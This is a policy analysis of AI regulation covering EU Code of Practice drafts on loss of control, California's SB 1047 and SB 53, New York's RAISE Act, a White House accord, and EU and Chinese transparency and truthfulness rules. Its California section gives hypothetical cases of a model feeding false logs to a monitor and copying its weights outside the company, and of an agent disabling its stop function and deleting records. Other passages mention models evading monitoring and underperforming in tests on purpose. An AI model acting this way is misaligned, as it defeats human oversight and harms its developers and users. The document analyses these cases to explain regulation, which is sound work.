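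### How the drafts of the Code changed

The experts needed four versions to arrive at that wording.

| Version | How it describes the risk | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Inability to control powerful autonomous" models | Six systemic risks, with automated AI research as a separate one |
| Second draft | "Loss of human oversight": inability to "oversee and control" such models | Five risks; automated AI research becomes part of this one; performance indicators |
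| Third draft, March 2025 | Loss of control | Four risks; large-scale discrimination leaves the compulsory list; no performance indicators |
| Final, July 2025 | Losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The same four risks |

Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes the first draft, and DLA Piper (2024) lists its six risks. METR, a research organisation, based its sample *Safety and Security Framework* mainly on the third draft. The sample uses "loss of control" as a heading and covers the same four risks as the final Code.

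The early drafts referred to control without defining it. The final text specifies the abilities to instruct, modify and shut down a model, which a tester can check separately. The word "reliably" makes the definition stricter, but the Code sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a model that obeys 98% of stop commands, as the crane in the Hangzhou example does, is under reliable control.

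The second draft included numerical indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. This was a small loss, because the indicators for safety frameworks mostly measured whether a company had completed its documents, and a company could have scored 100% even if nobody could shut down its model.

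A less noticeable deletion probably matters more. The second draft called for companies to define their risk levels, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final rule on risk levels omits this, so two companies can set different thresholds for loss of control.

### What a signatory must measure and report

A signatory first works out scenarios in which people could lose control of its model. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the risk levels it has set, which the Code calls tiers. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and CSET notes that this cycle continues until the risk is acceptable.

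The tiers must be measurable, and the company must add a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that its model, when told to evade the monitoring system, may succeed in at most 5% of attempts. In 400 attempts, the model succeeds 12 times, or 3%. This is below the limit, but with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%. A company that took the safety margin seriously would improve its monitoring and test again. However, it could also have set the limit at 10% from the start. The AI Office could challenge the company's justification for that limit, but the Code contains no figure to compare it with.

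This test measures capability, or what the model can do, whereas corrigibility is a propensity, or what the model tends to do without being asked. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities and makes propensities optional, so a signatory could set its tiers for loss of control without measuring corrigibility.

It makes sense to start with capabilities because a model that can't evade the monitoring system when it tries can't do so on its own initiative, and tests of propensity are hard to trust if models recognise them as tests. But a capability test also fails if the model holds back. To account for this, Samwald and colleagues count deliberate underperformance in tests as deception and require the safety margin to allow for capabilities that tests miss.

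The company then has to put its reasoning in writing:

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, the company's general plan | The company approves it at least two weeks before release and shares it within five business days | AI Office |
| Model Report | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report | AI Office |
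| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | AI Office |
| First report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Public summaries of the framework and Model Report | Required only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Public |

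In the Model Report, the company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must justify that. An official who suspects that a test was too easy can look at the samples and ask for more.

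The deadlines for reporting incidents depend mainly on the kind of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches also applies when a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. This deadline comes closest to a duty to report loss of control itself, because it applies even if no one is injured.

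A provider that stays outside the Code still has to meet Article 55 in some other way.

### California: from a shutdown duty to incident reports

California's first attempt, SB 1047, contained a more direct duty. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a model it covered.

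The meaning of "full shutdown" narrowed as the bill went through the legislature. The first version covered all copies of a model and all models derived from it. This alarmed developers who publish their models' weights, because they can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The final version covered only training and any models or derivatives that the developer controls. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in their safety plan when they would carry one out.

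The change solved a problem for open models, but it arguably excluded the case that worries safety researchers most. If a model copied itself to a server its developer could not reach, the developer would no longer control that copy, and the shutdown duty would not apply to it. The duty was easy to test for models the developer still controlled, because an inspector could have ordered a drill and timed how long the developer took to stop every copy.

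Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened an expert working group. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #63*, which calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement, on 29 September 2025.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must instead publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model. The Center for AI Safety explains that every three months they must also send the state's emergency office an assessment of the risks from internal use. All developers of frontier models, including smaller ones,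 must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the deadline is 24 hours in some cases.

### Which incidents count in California

A committee analysis by the California State Assembly sets out what "critical safety incident" means. Two kinds of incident involve a model that escapes its developer's control. One is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The other is deception, which has four conditions:

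1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
4. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

One of the remaining two kinds is unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury. The other is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

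Two hypothetical incidents show how these conditions work. In the first, a developer lets its model manage training jobs. A monitoring program pauses any agent that moves model weights, so the model feeds it false logs and copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company, but nobody is injured.

In the second, a shop uses an agent built on the same model to tidy up its customer records. An employee sends three stop commands. The agent notes in its log that the job is unfinished, disables the stop function and carries on, deleting two years of orders. The damage comes to $3 million.

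| Condition | The hidden copy | The ignored stop command |
|---|---|---|
| People lost control of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Death or bodily injury resulted | No | No |
| The model deceived its developer | Yes, with false logs | No, it recorded what it was doing |
| The aim was to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Yes | No |
| It happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Yes | Yes |
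| It demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably, because a capable model is now running out of reach | Doubtful |
| **The developer must report it** | Yes, as deception | No |

The ignored stop command is a clear failure of corrigibility, but the developer has no duty to report it under SB 53. If the same agent had been driving a forklift and broken a worker's foot, the developer would have had to report it, even though people would have had just as much control over the model. This part of the definition depends on the consequences of losing control. The deception condition is closer to the property researchers care about.

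Some summaries make the law look broader than it is. ZwillGen treats behaviour that results in loss of control as reportable in itself, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener lists "loss of model control" without mentioning injury.

A signatory to the EU's Code would probably have to report both incidents. The hidden copy falls under the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, and the deleted orders might count as serious harm to property, which has a 15-day deadline.

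The exception for tests is sensible, because developers who had to report every deception they provoked on purpose would have a reason to test less. It covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour, so a model that unexpectedly deceived its developer during a mathematics test could still trigger a report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

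| | As passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Defined by the cost of the computing power they use for training | Defined by revenue of more than $500 million |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

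Of these provisions, only the ban on releasing dangerous models required a model to be safe enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The ban was indeed vague, since nobody had agreed what an "unreasonable" risk was. But the amendment replaced much of the act with text from California's law rather than making the ban more specific. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards on the other.

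The definition of an incident also changed. The June 2025 version covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, if the event showed a greater risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury, so the agent that disabled its stop function might have qualified. New York made the duty easier to apply by adopting California's approach, but the duty now covers fewer early warnings.

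New York still goes further than California in some respects. It has the shorter deadline, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the department can write further rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mentions additional rules on disclosing who owns the company.

### Can the federal government override these laws?

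President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, and New York went ahead with its amendment to the RAISE Act.

Congress could still override the state laws by statute, or a court could strike them down. The administration wants one comprehensive federal law instead of many state ones, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) think the RAISE Act is in tension with that aim. The amended act leaves some room for compromise. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new state office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

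### The White House Accord

The federal government's own approach has so far been voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

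- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies should also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement is more demanding than most of SB 53 because it concerns the model's behaviour. The requirement followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. The requirement for an outside auditor also goes further than New York's RAISE Act. Earlier drafts of the act included third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After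 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

But the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. By the definition used here, it is closer to an ethics guideline than to a law, although it says legislators may eventually codify its measures. It does not displace either state law.

Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they agree on standards, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but has no common standard for judging whether those controls are good enough.

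### Why lawmakers ask for plans and reports

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency, so that lawmakers gather enough evidence to regulate later without halting the technology's development. The expert working group also recommended disclosure. The drafters of the EU's Code acknowledge that finding the most effective safety methods is still "an evolving challenge".

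Current research supports requiring companies to publish plans and report incidents rather than meet a numerical threshold. A statute that required a model to accept 99.9% of shutdown commands would need a test for corrigibility, and researchers have only indirect ones. A model might also pass because it detected that it was being tested. Legislators who fixed a threshold now could protect companies that met a meaningless number. A published plan at least gives employees, journalists and regulators something to compare with what a company does, and incident reports show where plans fail.

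The drawback is that each company largely decides what it promises. SB 53 punishes a developer for not following its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a commitment to "respond appropriately" is much harder to break than a commitment to shut down a misbehaving model within ten minutes. The law also creates no new liability for harm, according to Wiener's press release. A developer that follows a weak plan and reports on time complies with SB 53 even if it loses control of its model.

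The EU's Code limits this problem by requiring measurable tiers and giving the AI Office the test results behind them. California could have reduced it without waiting for better science through the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they control. An inspector could have checked this by timing a shutdown, without knowing a model's goals or whether it recognises a test.

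## Transparent: explanations, documents and labels in EU and Chinese law

California and New York make the largest AI developers publish their safety plans. EU and Chinese transparency rules apply to many more companies, but most of the information they require goes to particular recipients, such as a regulator, a business customer or a rejected loan applicant. A company can comply with all these rules without knowing how its model arrives at an output.

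### From three parts to five articles

The expert group's 2019 guidelines divided transparency into three parts. Traceability meant documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions. Explainability meant that people could understand those decisions and, if a system significantly affected their lives, demand a suitable explanation. Communication meant telling people that they were dealing with an AI system and what it could and could not do.

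The group wanted explanations to suit the person asking, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. It also accepted that people cannot always explain why a "black box" model produced a particular output. For those cases, it suggested substitutes such as traceability, auditing and clear communication about the system's capabilities. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) recounts that this work informed the drafting of the AI Act. The Act relies mainly on these substitutes, even when an explanation is possible.

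| Part in 2019 | Provision | Who provides it | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer get logs of the system's operation; authorities can request them |
| Traceability, communication | Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities and companies that build on the model get documentation; the public gets a summary of the training content |
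| Explainability, communication | Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer gets instructions for use |
| Explainability | Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The person affected gets an explanation of the decision |
| Communication | Article 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | People get notices and labels; software gets machine-readable marks |

Researchers, whom the group had named as possible recipients of an explanation, get only what is public.

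### Logs and technical files

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The European Parliament also wanted high-risk systems to record their energy consumption. The final article leaves out this requirement, but providers of general-purpose models must document their models' known or estimated energy use.

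The article lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. For a credit-scoring tool, a record of the time, the applicant's data, the software version and the score would probably be enough to comply. An investigator could learn from it what score the tool gave an applicant and when, but not why the tool gave that score.

The provider must also compile a technical file for the authorities. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices, the training data and the test results. According to the text on EUR-Lex, small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, as may somewhat larger "small mid-caps" since the Omnibus. The authorities can also demand the training data itself, and the source code if other evidence is insufficient.

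These duties make traceability more exact than it was in 2019, because an inspector can ask for the file and see what is missing.

### The definition Parliament wanted

Article 13 covers what the deployer of a high-risk system needs to know. Parliament tried to turn it into a duty to make systems interpretable. The final text (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) nearly restores the Commission's original wording.

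| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Users can "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately" | Providers and users can "reasonably understand the system's functioning" | Deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" |
| Definition of transparency | None | Using "all technical means available" to make the output "interpretable by the provider and the user" | None |
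| Explaining decisions to others | Not mentioned | Users know enough to explain decisions to the people affected | Not mentioned |
| What the instructions must cover on explanation | No separate item | "the degree to which the AI system can provide an explanation" | "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output |

Parliament's definition would have required providers to be able to interpret their own systems' output. The final article refers only to deployers, and they may be able to "interpret" output without understanding how the system produced it. If the instructions for a scoring tool list 540 points as a 9% chance of default, a loan officer can interpret that score even if neither the officer nor the provider knows how the network arrived at it.

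Lawyers noticed this ambiguity early. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) examined whether the Commission's draft contained any duty to explain, and found that the draft did not specify what interpretability required technically. The paper also warned that a strict reading might exclude neural networks from fields such as healthcare. The ambiguity remains because the legislators kept the sentence.

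*The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) observes that the Act uses "transparency" in preference to the researchers' terms "explainability" and "interpretability". Whether a system is explainable depends on whether a person understands it, while "transparency" sounds like a measurable property of the system. This makes the word attractive for technical standards, but people applying such a standard could then measure the documents instead of anyone's understanding.

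The loss of Parliament's definition had limited significance, because the definition referred to the system's output, which is less than interpretability in the researchers' sense, and tied the duty to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. The Commission has since interpreted the same phrase in Article 50 to mean accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The tools that translate a model's internal activity into text would probably have failed that test in 2026, since their own developers still had doubts about their reliability.

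But Parliament's standard would have risen as such tools improved. It would have applied when a provider placed a system on the market, so each new system would have had to use the methods generally accepted by then. The final text does not clearly require providers to adopt new interpretability methods, even after a breakthrough.

From December 2027, Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems in the listed uses to supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 13 therefore gives transparency a more precise meaning as documentation, because an inspector can check each item, but a provider can comply even if the system is not interpretable.

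### A right to the "main elements"

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when a deployer relies on the system for a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Parliament introduced the right in a broader form. Its version entitled people to the main parameters of the decision and the related input data, and it referred to Article 13, under which the deployer would have learned how the system worked. The final version mentions neither the parameters nor the data.

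This makes the change to Article 13 more serious. The applicant asks the bank for an explanation, but the bank may know only what the software company put in the instructions. Parliament had connected the two duties so that the bank would have the information before the applicant asked for it. Now the bank can truthfully tell her that a score contributed to the refusal and that her debts mattered, but it may have little to add.

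The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. A loan applicant would often rely instead on data protection law, which the courts have begun to interpret, or on the new consumer credit rules. Those rules entitle her to an explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing.

A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order the disclosure of logs, documentation and datasets. *Explainability in AI Policies* treats such disclosure as a way to get an explanation from the deployer when the system itself provides none.

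### What model developers hand over

Article 53 sets the documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer must prepare technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training methods and energy use, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own systems a shorter set of documents on its capabilities and limits, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Of these, developers of open-source models need only publish the summary, unless their model has systemic risk.

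Parliament had proposed a summary of copyrighted training data only. The final text covers all training content, so developers don't have to decide what is under copyright. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, and most also list the top 10%, by volume, of the web domains they scraped. A newspaper can therefore find out whether its website was a major source. But the summary only describes the training data, so it could show that a model trained on a million court judgments without explaining why the model gives a particular legal answer.

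### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 deals with whether people know they are talking to an AI system or looking at its output. *Post-Hoc Explanations* described the duties in the 2021 draft as disclosing that someone uses AI, not how, and this is still true of the final article.

The duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had approved its guidelines two weeks earlier, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in every language version. That happened in November. The guidelines are not binding, but they will influence how national authorities enforce the article.

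Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a chatbot's provider has to design the system so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or noting that the system "uses LLMs". One prominent notice will usually do, but riskier settings, such as financial advice or companion apps, are likely to need reminders. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

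A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the system is AI. The 2026 guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding tool available only to professional developers. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

The Commission says that an AI agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, so an agent that phones a restaurant would have to name the person it is booking for. Article 50 covers only the first disclosure, so a provider could challenge the second in court.

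### Marks that software can read

Providers must also mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can recognise them. The marks and the means of detecting them must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) criticises the article for not giving an operational definition of any of these four criteria.

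The guidelines now define these terms. A reliable method, for instance, accurately distinguishes AI-generated content from other content under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations or deliberate attacks. But the guidelines set no maximum error rate, and even a small error rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500. A detector that catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 475 AI essays and 95 human ones, so one in six of the accused students would be innocent.

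*AI Watermarking* (2026), which compares labelling laws with what the technology can do, finds the same problem more widely. Bills give little detail on properties such as robustness or the trade-offs between them, and it is unclear how anyone will establish a violation.

The Code of Practice gives companies more to work with. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the voluntary code on 10 June. The Commission and the board of member-state representatives found it adequate in July, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. They concluded that no single technique currently meets all four criteria, so signatories generally have to combine two:

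- **Signed metadata:** a digitally signed record in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated. It can disappear when someone takes a screenshot.
- **An imperceptible watermark:** a pattern in the content itself, which is harder to remove.

Simpler requirements apply to free-form text because it cannot carry metadata. Robust methods for marking text remain limited. Signatories to the Code must also offer detection tools, generally free, and make watermark detection work across providers by 2 February 2027. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 50 and can expect authorities to ask how its methods compare with the Code.

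For systems already on the market, the Omnibus extended the deadline to start marking their output to 2 December 2026, which has now passed. Summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark, but spellchecking, translation and source code do not.

Article 50's marking requirement also doesn't cover an agent's intermediate steps, including its chain of thought. This makes sense, because marking text that nobody sees wouldn't protect anyone. But it means that Article 50, which most people will encounter as the EU's rule on AI transparency, does not cover the one kind of model reasoning that people can read.

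Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They need not label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Faegre Drinker notes that a routine review does not qualify. Social media platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under the article, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve the labels.

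### Algorithm filing in China

China first required disclosure to the regulator. Since March 2022, operators of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of starting a service. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and the information they propose to make public. They then display their filing number with a link to the public part of the filing.

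China's regulator published the first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. The public entries describe roughly what each algorithm is for and how it works, but only the authorities see the self-assessments. Later rules extended filing to synthetic media and to generative AI services that could influence public opinion.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms named transparency as a principle. The Cyberspace Administration's April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures for generative AI did not mention it, but the final version, which the agency issued with six other bodies that July, did.

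| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| General duties | No mention of transparency | Providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to "increase the transparency" of generative AI services |
| Training data and algorithms | At the authorities' request, providers supply necessary information that could affect users' trust and choices | Providers explain these matters to the authorities during inspections |

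The final text added the word "transparency" but dropped the reference to users' trust. In both versions, the authorities decide when a provider has to explain its training data, but the draft at least treated this as something users might care about. The new phrase doesn't set a test for transparency or specify who should receive the information, so a provider could cite almost any published description of its service as an effective measure. By the definition used here, the phrase hollows out the word, although the inspection duty behind it is quite specific.

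China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives individuals a right to an explanation. If an automated decision significantly affects someone's interests, they can ask the company to explain it and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

### Visible and hidden labels

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are far more specific. Providers must add visible labels to content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as chatbot replies, synthetic voices and generated faces. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that contains the provider's name or code and a content number.

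The mandatory standard requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. An inspector can check these labels simply by measuring the lettering or listening to the file.

Unlike the EU, China also requires platforms to look for labels. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself detects traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This should catch more unlabelled content than the EU's approach, but it may also lead platforms to mark genuine photographs as suspect.

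If a user asks, the provider may supply a file without the visible label, as long as it makes the user's responsibilities clear and keeps a record for at least six months. Nobody may "maliciously" remove or forge a label. *AI Watermarking* warns that bans on removal could criminalise everyday activities and important research. The word "maliciously" reduces that danger, since someone who crops a label out of a holiday picture presumably has no malice.

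### One rejected loan

Suppose a bank in the EU starts using a new credit-scoring tool in January 2028, too late for the exemption for older systems. The tool is a neural network from a software company. A second company supplies a chatbot that tells applicants the result. The chatbot carries the second company's brand and runs on that company's own general-purpose model.

An applicant asks to borrow €15,000. The tool gives her 540 points, below the bank's minimum of 560, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The chatbot tells her that the main reason was her existing debt.

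| | About the scoring tool | About the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The technical file, the bank's fundamental rights assessment and, on request, the logs and training data | On request, documentation of the model's design and training |
| Bank | Instructions with the tool's accuracy, known risks and the meaning of a score; logs | Little by right, because it did not build the chatbot |
| Applicant | That the bank used the tool, what role it played and the main elements of the decision | That she is talking to AI |
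| Outside researcher | The tool's entry in the EU's public database, with the instructions and a brief description of its logic | The public summary of the training content; what a detection tool reveals |

Although she would deal with one bank, the national financial supervisor would normally be responsible for the scoring tool, while the AI Office would supervise the chatbot's provider. The AI Office would have this role under the amended Article 75 on EUR-Lex because the same company made both the chatbot and its underlying model.

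Now suppose the bank reruns her application several times, changing one detail each time:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 less debt | 563 | Accepted |
| One more year in her job | 561 | Accepted |
| A different postcode | 566 | Accepted |

The chatbot's explanation is one of three that are all true. The bank could choose the one least likely to cause a complaint and never mention the postcode, which might point to discrimination. The central objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations* is that the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it often have opposing interests, and the methods leave the company enough freedom to choose a convenient answer. A regulator with access to the tool could repeat the test, but the applicant could not, and she would have no particular reason to suspect that her postcode mattered.

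In China, she could also ask the bank for an explanation, but she might not be able to refuse the decision as solely automated, because the loan officer signed it. The chatbot's provider would label its replies and, if the service could influence public opinion, file its algorithm. The scoring tool matters more to her than the chatbot, but it would probably need no filing because it does not influence public opinion.

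Even if the regulators, the bank, the applicant and the researcher pooled everything the EU rules give them, they would not know how the network combined the applicant's debt, job and postcode into 540 points. The logs record the score, and the reruns show what would have changed it. They also would not know whether the chatbot worked out its explanation from the score or merely wrote something plausible, since no article requires its provider to disclose the model's reasoning.

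The software company could instead have used a simple points table that adds points for steady work and subtracts points for each missed payment. The technical file would then contain the entire scoring method, and the bank could recalculate the score by hand. The Act's transparency duties are the same for both designs, but Parliament's definition would have given the company a reason to prefer the table, or at least to find out what its network was doing.

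## Truthful in China: from true output to effective measures

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed in its draft rules for generative AI that generated content 应当真实准确 ("shall be true and accurate"). The final text, issued three months later, instead required providers to 采取有效措施 ("take effective measures") to improve accuracy and reliability. The national standard that followed sets exact pass marks for keeping out prohibited content, but none for accuracy.

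### From a duty of result to a duty of effort

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The table compares the draft with the final version, the Interim Measures.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability |
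| Training data | Providers can ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to enhance the same four qualities |
| Banned falsehoods | "false information" | "false and harmful information" |
| Correction | If output breaks any of the rules, providers filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | If providers find illegal content, they promptly remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
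| Fines where no higher law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None, though the authorities can suspend the service |

Lawyers distinguish between a duty of result and a duty of effort. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon has a duty of result, so arriving at 1 p.m. breaks the promise even if traffic caused the delay. A doctor usually has a duty of effort, so a patient who stays ill has to show that the doctor treated her carelessly.

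Under the draft, a provider would have been in breach if its chatbot gave a traveller the wrong time for the last train even once, however careful the provider had been. Under the final text, an authority has to examine the provider's measures, such as checking the chatbot's answers against a timetable. The legal scholars Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call this a shift from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations.

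The word "effective" keeps some connection to the result, since a measure that changes nothing is hardly effective. But a provider that reduced its error rate from 30% to 28% would have improved its accuracy, and the Measures set no baseline for deciding whether that is enough.

The final rule on correction weakened the duty further. Under the draft, the wrong train time would have broken the rule on truth, and the provider would have had three months to stop the model from repeating it. The final rule applies only to illegal content, so it doesn't cover a harmless mistake like this one.

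The CAC had good reasons to change the draft. No language model provider could have guaranteed that every answer was true, and a rule that everyone breaks lets officials choose whom to punish. The draft also made no exception for fiction, so, read literally, it would have barred chatbots from writing fairy tales. The final text deals with this by tying the measures to the type of service. However, the CAC could have kept a duty of result and made it achievable, for example by setting a maximum error rate for factual questions.

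### Who asked for the change

Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that companies and lawyers publicly objected to the draft, questioning whether anyone could ensure the authenticity of training data taken from the open internet or generated by other models. They write that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes tied to bodies such as the industry ministry, appear to have influenced the revisions to the draft through their input.

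In *Comparative analysis of the ‘Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence Services’*, Cai and Zhu (2023), two lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun, present the new wording more directly as a response to commentators' criticism of the phrase "true and accurate". The law firm Han Kun also credits public feedback for the revisions in general.

Seven scholars also had some success, though on a different point. They proposed limiting the compulsory security assessment to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does this.

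The ministries' role is harder to establish. The CAC published the draft alone, but issued the final version with six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry and the national planning commission, whose jobs include promoting AI. The official order shows that the CAC approved the text on 23 May 2023, only 13 days after the consultation closed, and that the other six agreed to it. An official Q&A cites President Xi Jinping's instruction to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. This evidence fits a compromise between control and growth, but it is unclear who first proposed the words "effective measures".

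### What stayed absolute

The first paragraph of Article 4 does not mention effort. Anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They may not (不得) generate content that incites subversion, harms the national image or promotes terrorism. Other banned categories include "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息).

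The last of these bans became narrower. The draft prohibited any false information, so a wrong founding date for a bank would have breached it. Under the final text, the falsehood must also be harmful, and the whole list refers to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. If the chatbot invented a report that the bank could not repay its depositors, the ban would probably apply, and the provider could not defend itself by showing that it had taken careful measures.

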